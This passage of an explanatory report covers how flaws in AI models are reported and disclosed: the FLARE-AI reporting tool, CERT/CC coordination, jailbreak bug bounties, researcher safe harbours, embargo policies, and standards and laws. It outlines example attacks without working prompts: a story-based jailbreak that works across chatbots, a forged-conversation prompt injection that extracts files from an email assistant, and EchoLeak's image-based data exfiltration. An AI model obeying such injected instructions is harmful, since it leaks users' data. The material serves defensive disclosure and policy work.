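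The teacher with the quiz flaw would start with the yes-or-no questions about past harm, bad intent and child sexual abuse material. The first two answers sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The teacher answers yes only to the question about bad intent, and so gets questions about attackers. Someone reporting that a shop's AI assistant gives dangerous cleaning tips would not get those questions.

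Next the teacher names the affected system, or selects "unknown", and can leave contact details. FLARE-AI shows links to the product's policies, which makes it easier to identify the rule the flaw breaks. The teacher chooses the kinds of harm from a list before describing the flaw, and rates the severity separately for individuals and for society. Researchers had pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but do serious damage at scale. The teacher can then add steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence and any plans to publish.

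In the eighth and last step, FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The teacher can download the file and send it personally, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and databases, with the likely ones already selected. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report by default.

The sample report in the paper describes a researcher who extracted part of the internal weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but it lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. FLARE-AI uses that field to suggest recipients. The mistake wouldn't matter here because all three models belong to OpenAI, but if the description had mentioned another company's model, that company might never have received the report. The sample also gives the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon", because statistics on how often a flaw appears are optional. This keeps the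 form short, but most reports at DEF CON failed because they lacked such evidence.

If the reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI blocks the report and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database had guidance of this kind on its form. Some child-safety experts had suggested a separate process that would send the evidence to the authorities and only a notice naming the affected model to the developer. Blocking the report is legally safer, but the developer may not hear about the problem through FLARE-AI.

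FLARE-AI's routing of reports was mostly unfinished at launch. On 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and said that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. To report a flaw to any other organisation, the reporter had to download a file and send it themselves, using a list of recipients that FLARE-AI suggested.

The best-documented connection since then is to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform for handling vulnerability reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes it as one of FLARE-AI's reporting pathways, but neither the university nor Zhu and colleagues say how many reports have been delivered. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

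### Why a shared flaw needs a coordinator

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has long coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. VINCE, a platform sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lets the reporter, the affected companies and the coordinator discuss a case in private. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists AI among the technologies it covers and describes five stages, in which CISA collects and validates a report, analyses the risk with the vendors, works with them on a fix, gives users time to apply it, and then discloses the flaw publicly.

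A flaw that affects one product can go through these stages without much help. Suppose the bedtime story about the owl works on chatbots from five companies. The person who found it may have tried only two of them, and companies have little reason to warn their competitors. If the first company to block the story also makes it public, the other four are exposed. Somebody has to test the remaining products, bring in the companies that use those models in their own products, and agree with all of them on a date for making the flaw public.

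When a report reaches VINCE from FLARE-AI, specialists at CERT/CC and the AI security team at its institute review it and, if it seems justified, contact the affected companies. They can also publish a vulnerability note, which describes a problem without first settling how many CVE identifiers it needs. CERT/CC had already published such a note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), about two techniques that worked on several companies' services.

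The US government's newer Gold Eagle programme mostly handles a different problem. The White House (2026) set it up to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities because AI tools were finding them faster than people could deal with them. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle validates reports and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements become cases in VINCE. An alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), quotes CISA's instruction to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure".

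A bug that an AI model finds in a web server would therefore go to Gold Eagle. The flaw in the owl story is in the AI model itself, so it would go to VINCE or the developers. The same people may still have to divide their time between the two kinds of report. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but said it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

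### Too many reports

Easier reporting also means more duplicates. Suppose 100 people discover the owl story, and each uses FLARE-AI to send a report to ten organisations. Once the routing works, those organisations will receive a total of 1,000 reports of one flaw. The reports won't be identical, because one person's story may feature an owl and another's a parrot. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues about duplicates and suggested comparing reports by meaning instead of looking for exact matches.

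FLARE-AI can't easily merge duplicate reports because it normally keeps no reports to compare, so each recipient has to sort out the duplicates alone. A central store would solve this, but Longpre and colleagues point out that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. A coordinator such as CERT/CC seems better suited to merging reports, since it has to keep case files anyway.

Even with all the reports in one place, it is hard to decide which ones describe the same flaw. Software cataloguers ask whether a developer could fix one problem without fixing the other. A chatbot's developer could apply roughly the same test by rerunning the prompts from both reports after a fix. If both sets of prompts stop working, the reports can share an entry. Duplicates are still worth counting, because 100 independent discoveries are good evidence that attackers will find the flaw too.

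Low-quality reports are harder to handle, because each one takes time to dismiss. The DEF CON panel gave a full review only to reports that passed quick checks. If a full review takes two hours, 1,000 reports need 2,000 hours. If a five-minute check removes 80% of them first, the total falls to about 480 hours. But a quick check will also reject some badly written reports of serious flaws, so reporters need a way to revise and resubmit, as they had at DEF CON.

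Requiring statistics would deter careless reporters, though less so now that an AI agent can produce a convincing report with 40 invented conversations. Automatic verification, which Cattell and colleagues proposed, is a better defence. The recipient's computer reruns the prompts and compares the failure rate with the reported one before anyone reads the report. This requires a reliable automatic judge, and flaws that depend on a private file or a long conversation may be impossible to reproduce this way.

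McGregor and colleagues also recommend ranking reporters by their track record, as the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd does. Some DEF CON submissions contained claims that their own data contradicted, and a company could block people who submit such reports. However, a reputation system conflicts with anonymity, and newcomers start with no record. Persistent pseudonyms would be a reasonable compromise. VINCE already lets reporters use an email address and username that don't identify them while taking part in the discussion of their case.

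### When nobody answers

The recipient of a report may not read it. FLARE-AI's design lets recipients send back status updates, but only if they choose to connect their systems. Many AI vendors have no reporting channel, and a better reporting form helps with those companies only if a coordinator can find someone to contact.

The appeal panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem of developers who never respond, because it hears appeals only against rejections. The panel could take up a case itself if the developer didn't respond by a deadline, like the CVE Program's 72 hours. It would still need the developer to provide data and accept its decision.

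CISA has more leverage because it may publish a vulnerability as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even without a patch, if the vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule. With ordinary software, publication warns customers, who can disconnect the product or switch to another. But publishing a working jailbreak would mostly help attackers, since a chatbot's users can't repair the model. A notice that leaves out the method would still help a business that has built an agent on the model, because the business could restrict what the agent can do until the developer responds.

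## What researchers may test and publish

Researchers can get into trouble just for testing an AI system, before they have anything to report. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a weapon, a researcher has to ask it to, which the company's rules usually forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that breaking an AI company's usage policy also breaks its terms of service. The company can then close the researcher's account or take legal action, even if the test was meant to make the product safer.

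According to the paper, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, had reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

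Lawsuits are a more distant risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone for using a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone for bypassing technical protection on copyrighted work. Whether a jailbreak does either is legally complicated. Most of the legal threats Longpre and colleagues mention concern ordinary security research or social media, but OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking its models to build a copyright case.

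Because of these risks, some researchers tested milder attacks than the ones they thought important, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, because they could run those on their own computers and had no account to lose. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone who had already given up on this research, so it may understate the problem.

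### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two separate promises:

- *A legal safe harbour.* The company won't sue anyone who follows its disclosure policy. It waives the terms of service for that research and treats the testing as authorised under anti-hacking law. If someone else sues, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.
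- *A technical safe harbour.* The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It also offers independent review of applications for access, an appeals process, and reinstatement for anyone it has suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers stay within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

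Attackers might claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people actually do, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who extracts weapon instructions and sells them gets none. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company's monitoring has to react the same day, when a researcher and an attacker may be typing the same thing. The paper therefore suggests that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could review suspensions afterwards through a transparent appeals process. Vouching would prevent more mistakes, but it would do little for talented amateurs without an institution.

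Neither promise protects anyone from criminal law. Producing certain images is a crime in some countries, even for a tester. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a study of whether a chatbot gives biased advice may not count as security research. HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes for others, asked the department to clarify how its policy applied to AI. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

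Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer offering comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its client companies can choose to adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue over authorised research, and to support researchers if a third party sues.

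HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists attempts to bypass a model's safety behaviour as covered research. But adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which systems a company has opened to testing, so a company could display HackerOne's badge and still exclude its chatbot.

The most important detail is probably who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues criticised Meta and Anthropic in 2024 for reserving that decision to themselves, and HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't make it alone. In the May 2026 policy for its security bounty, Anthropic still promises not to sue people who act in good faith "in our sole determination". The policy also says that Anthropic will generally presume good faith if researchers follow the rules, so the danger to a careful researcher looks small. The programme's exclusion of jailbreaks is a bigger gap. Anthropic gives an email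 address for reporting them, but a researcher who uses it can't be sure that the promise applies.

### What the developers accept and pay for

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. The three programmes below accept jailbreaks for dangerous subjects, on very different terms. Anthropic announced the cyber programme after the dispute over Claude Fable 5. This report takes that programme's terms from the description in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The other terms come mainly from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and OpenAI's (2026) announcement of its Bio Bounty Program.

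| | Anthropic, cyber | Anthropic, biological | OpenAI, biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge |
| Who may take part | Anyone | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
| Top reward | None | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No | Yes | Yes |
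| Publication | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with permission, even after a fix | Only with permission |
| Telling other developers | Allowed | Only with permission | Not clearly allowed |

Participants in Anthropic's biological programme sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but not the jailbreaks, the test questions or details of the safeguards. Anthropic may use or publish whatever they submit. It grades submissions with an internal rubric, so participants can't check in advance how much a finding is worth.

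The biological programmes also define success narrowly. In an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), a single prompt had to get answers to all ten challenge questions from a fresh conversation. Ten prompts that each got one answer would have given an attacker the same information but would not have met the challenge. A bounty needs a clear criterion for success, but an unclaimed prize under such a rule is weak evidence that an attacker couldn't get the answers another way.

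OpenAI's rules are more generous to research on agents than on chatbots. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). If the accountancy firm's email assistant were an OpenAI product, the forged conversation that worked 7 times in 20 would not qualify, although an attacker who sent it three times would have about a 73% chance of getting a file. The programme excludes jailbreaks, with case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. The exclusion sensibly rules out trivial reports, such as getting ChatGPT to swear, but the exceptions leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement.

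Ordinary software flaws pay better than flaws in AI models. OpenAI's security bounty now offers up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Few people will reach these maximums, but someone who can break both websites and models still has a financial reason to work on websites. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's own warning that researchers without a well-paid, legitimate outlet may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

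### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google launched a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, with a top reward of $30,000. SecurityWeek reports that researchers had by then earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products, and that the new programme excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google said that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with a model's content, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It asked people to report these problems through the feedback buttons in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

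OpenAI used to give nearly the same reason, describing model safety issues in an older version of its Bugcrowd rules as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It still excludes jailbreaks from its public programmes, but it found a way to pay for some by setting a narrow challenge with a fixed list of questions. The difficulty Google describes is therefore real, but it can be overcome in some cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes are always slow, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

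Their stronger complaint is about the feedback buttons. When they tried the buttons, they could mark a reply as unsafe but couldn't explain the method that had produced it, and they got neither a receipt nor a way to follow the report. A separate legal form warned that Google might take no action. Google's reason for not paying for jailbreaks doesn't justify making them hard to report, and a monitored email address would solve much of this problem.

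A reporting address is useful only if someone reads the reports sent to it. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model problems from its bounty and directs them to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without answering, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know.

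### The dispute over secrecy

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, think the biological programmes' NDAs protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. A participant can't tell a government about a jailbreak without the company's permission, or say years later how long the company took to fix it. If the jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the NDA may stop the finder from warning the competitor. Some skilled people won't sign these NDAs, and others skip the programmes and post their jailbreaks on social media.

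They add that outsiders who don't join a bounty programme have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. The form doesn't cover chemical weapons or other companies' models.

Developers have a serious argument for keeping working jailbreaks private. Users can't fix the model themselves, so publishing a jailbreak mostly helps attackers, and a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model.

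Independent researchers often reach the same conclusion, as MLCommons did with its benchmark prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study that jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the general strategies that worked, such as pretending to have an academic purpose, but withholds the exact wording. The author didn't notify the companies, reasoning that these strategies were already widely known.

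Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't want companies to publish working jailbreaks either. Their proposed NDA would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. It would let a researcher describe the work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed, and report it to governments and other affected developers at any time. The disagreement is therefore over disclosing that a jailbreak exists, how severe it is, who else is exposed and whether the company has dealt with it. The case for keeping these facts secret is much weaker, because knowing that someone broke a model gives an attacker some encouragement but doesn't show them how to do it.

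Even the name of a general strategy may be enough for a skilled attacker to reconstruct the prompt, and one detail about a filter can suggest how to get around it. A workable agreement would have to specify how much description is safe, and the two sides would probably disagree about the most important cases.

### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their severity rubrics in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Where a company grades the submissions it receives, an independent expert should ideally hear appeals. The company would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include each overruled decision. This would reveal systematic under-grading without forcing the company to accept every appeal.

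In the longer term they propose an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, to do the following:

- accept reports all year and check who is submitting them
- grade each jailbreak against one rubric
- tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo
- help the developers share fixes
- pay the finder from a fund that the developers provide
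- publish figures on how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

They regard FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC as an early step towards this.

The clearing house would make sure competitors got a warning, but it would also create new risks. More people would know about each jailbreak, and any of them could leak it. If ten organisations each had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. The companies being graded would also pay for the bounties, so the clearing house would need rules to stop them from withdrawing money after a bad result.

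Getting developers to participate may be harder still. US officials responded to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 with export controls, which gives developers an obvious reason to resist automatic reports to governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another reason. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help people sue its developer for negligence. They have no direct evidence that a company has ignored a report for this reason, but if the incentive is real, a voluntary clearing house would attract the most careful companies and miss those that never answer reports.

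### How long should an embargo last?

An embargo needs an end date so that a company can't stall publication. Longpre and colleagues' safe harbour proposal applies the usual 90-day limit to AI. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish in its security-bounty policy, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. The policy sets no time limit, so Anthropic can delay indefinitely.

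A fixed-length embargo is easy to enforce, but jailbreak fixes are usually partial, so it is often unclear what the developer should have achieved by the deadline. Anthropic's new filter for the Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, still missed a small share of attempts, which may be enough for a persistent attacker. The researcher and developer could agree at the start on a test of whether the jailbreak is fixed, such as no more than one success in 1,000 attempts with new variants of the prompt. The embargo would end when the model passed the test or the deadline arrived, whichever came first.

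Old techniques also keep working on newer models. Besides the known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, 0DIN counted 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, the model between them. Anthropic may never have received some of these jailbreaks, so the counts don't show that weaknesses came back after Anthropic had fixed them. But a prompt that is safe to publish when one model resists it could become dangerous again when the next model appears. It seems better to disclose that the flaw exists on schedule, but keep the prompt private for longer and rerun it on each new model.

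Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. An embargo gives businesses that run the model time to add a filter, but an attacker with a private copy won't add one. No waiting period therefore makes the full attack method safe to publish. Researchers could instead wait briefly and then publish a warning that omits the method, which would help businesses choose a different model.

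A model available only through the company's own service is the easiest case, because the company can change it for everyone at once. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules, asks how an embargo should work when a universal jailbreak affects every customer of such a service. Customers have no patch to install, so the public notice could come out soon after the fix.

The rules for bugs that AI models find in other people's software are separate from jailbreak embargoes. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual wait before disclosure of those bugs from 90 days to 30 or 45, partly because a second model is increasingly likely to find the same bug. That reasoning applies to jailbreaks too, since secrecy achieves less when attackers can find the technique themselves. Yet Anthropic sets a deadline for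 other companies' bugs, and its biological programme sets none for jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models. The danger of publishing a biological jailbreak justifies keeping the prompt secret, but it doesn't justify an open-ended ban on saying that the jailbreak existed.

### Transluce's answer

The research lab Transluce adopted a policy in August 2026 that sets different rules for different kinds of flaw. It treats a finding as a *security vulnerability* if people widely agree that the behaviour is bad, attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce puts a small minority of jailbreaks in this category, such as universal ones and those that give serious help with cyber or biological attacks. It classes most other problems with a model's behaviour as *behavioural flaws*, including flattery, manipulation and poor handling of mental health crises.

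If Transluce found a universal jailbreak in a company's chatbot, it would normally tell the company first and go public within the next 60 days, unless both sides agreed to an extension and the company was making a real effort to fix the problem. If the jailbreak seemed likely to work on other models, Transluce could warn their developers too. When it published, it could leave out details that would mainly help attackers. It could also withhold some of the attack prompts from the company to use in a later retest.

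Suppose Transluce finds that the chatbot encourages users who describe paranoid delusions. This information would help families choosing a chatbot but be of little use to attackers. Transluce would ask whether a specific fix exists, whether the company is likely to make it during a short delay in publication, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. If the problem needs years of research, waiting 60 days achieves nothing, and Transluce could publish at once.

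This is better than a uniform embargo because it ties the delay to what the delay can accomplish. But the definition leaves a gap, because a dangerous jailbreak with no feasible fix fails the third condition. On a strict reading, it is only a behavioural flaw, and the developer has no assurance of advance notice. Transluce's exception for hazardous information covers most of the danger, since it allows the lab to withhold details indefinitely, especially for models with public weights. It would be simpler to let the method's danger determine how much to publish, and to use the prospect of a fix only to decide when.

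Transluce may also refuse to give a developer advance notice if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, but their users bear some of the risk if a flaw becomes public before anyone has tried to fix it.

When Transluce has signed an NDA in exchange for special access to a model, the NDA takes precedence over the policy. Transluce says it will then try to follow the spirit of the policy within the agreement. An evaluator with special access may well find the most serious flaws, and the 60-day limit could fail to apply to them unless Transluce negotiates it into the contract before testing starts.

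## What formal standards and laws require

Transluce's policy binds only Transluce, but a formal standard or a law could make every developer look for weaknesses and accept reports of them. Several such documents exist or are in preparation from ISO and its partner the IEC, the European standards body ETSI, NIST, the EU, the White House and FAR.AI.

| Document | Status | Finding weaknesses | Disclosure | Who checks |
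|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | In development | How to plan, run and document a red-team test | Covers reporting of findings | Nobody yet; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | In development | Benchmarks and red teaming for text generators | Covers documentation of results | Nobody yet; voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | Tests before release, before deployment and after major updates | Requires a public disclosure policy | No regulator; assessors can use a companion guide |
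| NIST and CAISI guidance | Partly final, partly draft | Recommends adversarial testing and careful benchmarking | Recommends sharing information on incidents | Nobody; CAISI tests some models by agreement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents go to the authorities | European Commission, with fines |
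| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems must resist attacks | Not covered in this article | Often the provider itself, then national authorities |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside audit of them | Not covered | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| FAR.AI Minimal Standard | Version 1.0, July 2026 | Models must resist a set of known jailbreaks | Not covered | FAR.AI, by testing models itself |

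### The two ISO projects

ISO/IEC 42119-7 will be a general guide to red teaming. The project's listing at Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, says the guide will cover definitions, risks and attack routes, planning, running and reporting tests, and fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. It is meant for all types of AI system, so the same text has to serve people testing spam filters and people testing email assistants. A shared text is reasonable for planning and record-keeping, which vary little between systems, but it can't give much guidance on which attacks to try. ISO's committee registered the project on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage.

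Another document in the same series, 42119-8, covers only systems that take text prompts and return text. Singapore proposed it, according to Smart Cities World, and delegates discussed it at a committee meeting there in April 2026. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page on which the British standards body invited comments on the proposal, argues that testers use fragmented methods with little consistency, and that developers increasingly want a common approach so that others can reproduce and compare their results. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but ISO still listed the project as newly registered.

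The proposal restricts red teaming to attacks made through prompts. It excludes data poisoning and the wider penetration testing that cybersecurity teams do, on the grounds that governments and companies mostly red-team with prompts today. This would standardise a practice that Sinha and colleagues criticise. In EchoLeak, for example, the data left the company when an employee's browser loaded an image, and a team that looked only at prompts and replies could easily miss that step.

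The proposal also rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts, which is understandable because the right number depends on the system and the harm. But a tester who tries a rarely successful attack only ten times will probably never see it work, and the proposal would still let them report a properly conducted test. The committee could fix this without setting a minimum by requiring testers to state the smallest success rate their test could reliably have detected. For example, a tester whose ten independent attempts all failed could claim only that the success rate is probably below about 26%.

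Both documents will be technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects still under technical development. Companies won't have to follow them, and ISO doesn't certify anyone itself.

### The European security standard

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), usually known by its number, EN 304 223, is a finished standard with 13 principles, which run from designing a system to disposing of its data. It covers any deployed AI system, including generative ones. ETSI (2026) says AI needs a separate standard because it has risks that ordinary software doesn't, such as data poisoning.

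The provisions on finding and reporting vulnerabilities are fairly demanding. Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, writes that organisations that develop or operate AI systems must publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy. Developers must test a system's security before releasing it, and operators are expected to test it again before using it. They must also rerun their evaluations and treat a major update as effectively a new release. The standard only encourages the use of independent testers. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and red teaming, so he naturally stresses these parts.

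This would be a real improvement for the accountancy firm with the email assistant. The supplier would have to test the assistant, the firm would test it again with its own client files in mind, and both would repeat the work when the supplier switched to a new model. The firm would also have somewhere to report the forged conversation used to extract a file, but the supplier might not treat that report as valid. A company could presumably meet the requirement with a policy that excludes jailbreaks, as OpenAI's does, because a policy can exclude them and still be clear.

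The standard is voluntary for companies, although national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI has a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms, so a customer could require an assessment before buying. Woolslayer expects the standard to influence audits and procurement in this way.

### American guidance

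NIST's main general guide is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which it still lists on its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). The framework recommends that organisations evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems. A 2024 companion profile for generative AI adds regular adversarial testing and suggests ways to record and share incidents. Both documents are voluntary, and NIST doesn't check whether anyone follows them. NIST's taxonomy of attacks defines terms for testers but doesn't set out a testing procedure.

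CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, gives more specific advice in its January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2. The draft explains how to choose an automated benchmark that fits the question, run it and report the result. This helps with the problems of denominators and judges, but the draft doesn't cover human red teamers, who have to change their approach as they go.

CAISI also tests models itself. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), it signed voluntary agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, the Associated Press reported in *AP sources* (2026), carried by PBS News, that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent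 division of the Commerce Department. Others rely on the centre's results. During a dispute between Anthropic and the government, for example, it checked Anthropic's claim that a new filter blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak, and such a check is less trustworthy if the testers answer to one side.

### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide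 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The article calls for evaluation using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". ISO is still drafting most of those protocols for red teaming, so for now much of the guidance comes from a code of practice published in July 2025. Developers who sign it normally have to bring in independent external evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. That is shorter than the usual 90-day embargo, and far better than the open-ended confidentiality of some bounty programmes. However, these protections cover only evaluators to whom a company gives access under the code, not everyone who finds a jailbreak.

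Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that it complies by other means.

Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or form part of a medical device. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Depending on the system, this can include defences against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. A homework helper would probably be high-risk if it marked pupils' exams, but probably not if it only gave hints. Most AI shop assistants and general chatbots fall outside the article. For many of the uses it covers, providers assess their own systems before sale, and national authorities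 can investigate afterwards.

These duties have not begun. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready.

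### The White House accord and the secret framework

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways
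- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has dealt with the problems it found
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of this creates a legal duty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

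The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

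The deadlines are in an odd order, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to know what the auditors will audit. A White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company writes its own. A company could then pass its audit by setting modest standards and meeting them. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

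In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) also asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance. AEF-1's conditions on access, funding and control of the final report would be one place to start, and the companies could adopt them in their contracts before the end of the month.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers take part voluntarily, according to Newsday (2026). The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, and Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* (2026) warns that developers may not learn the exact thresholds until the agency has decided.

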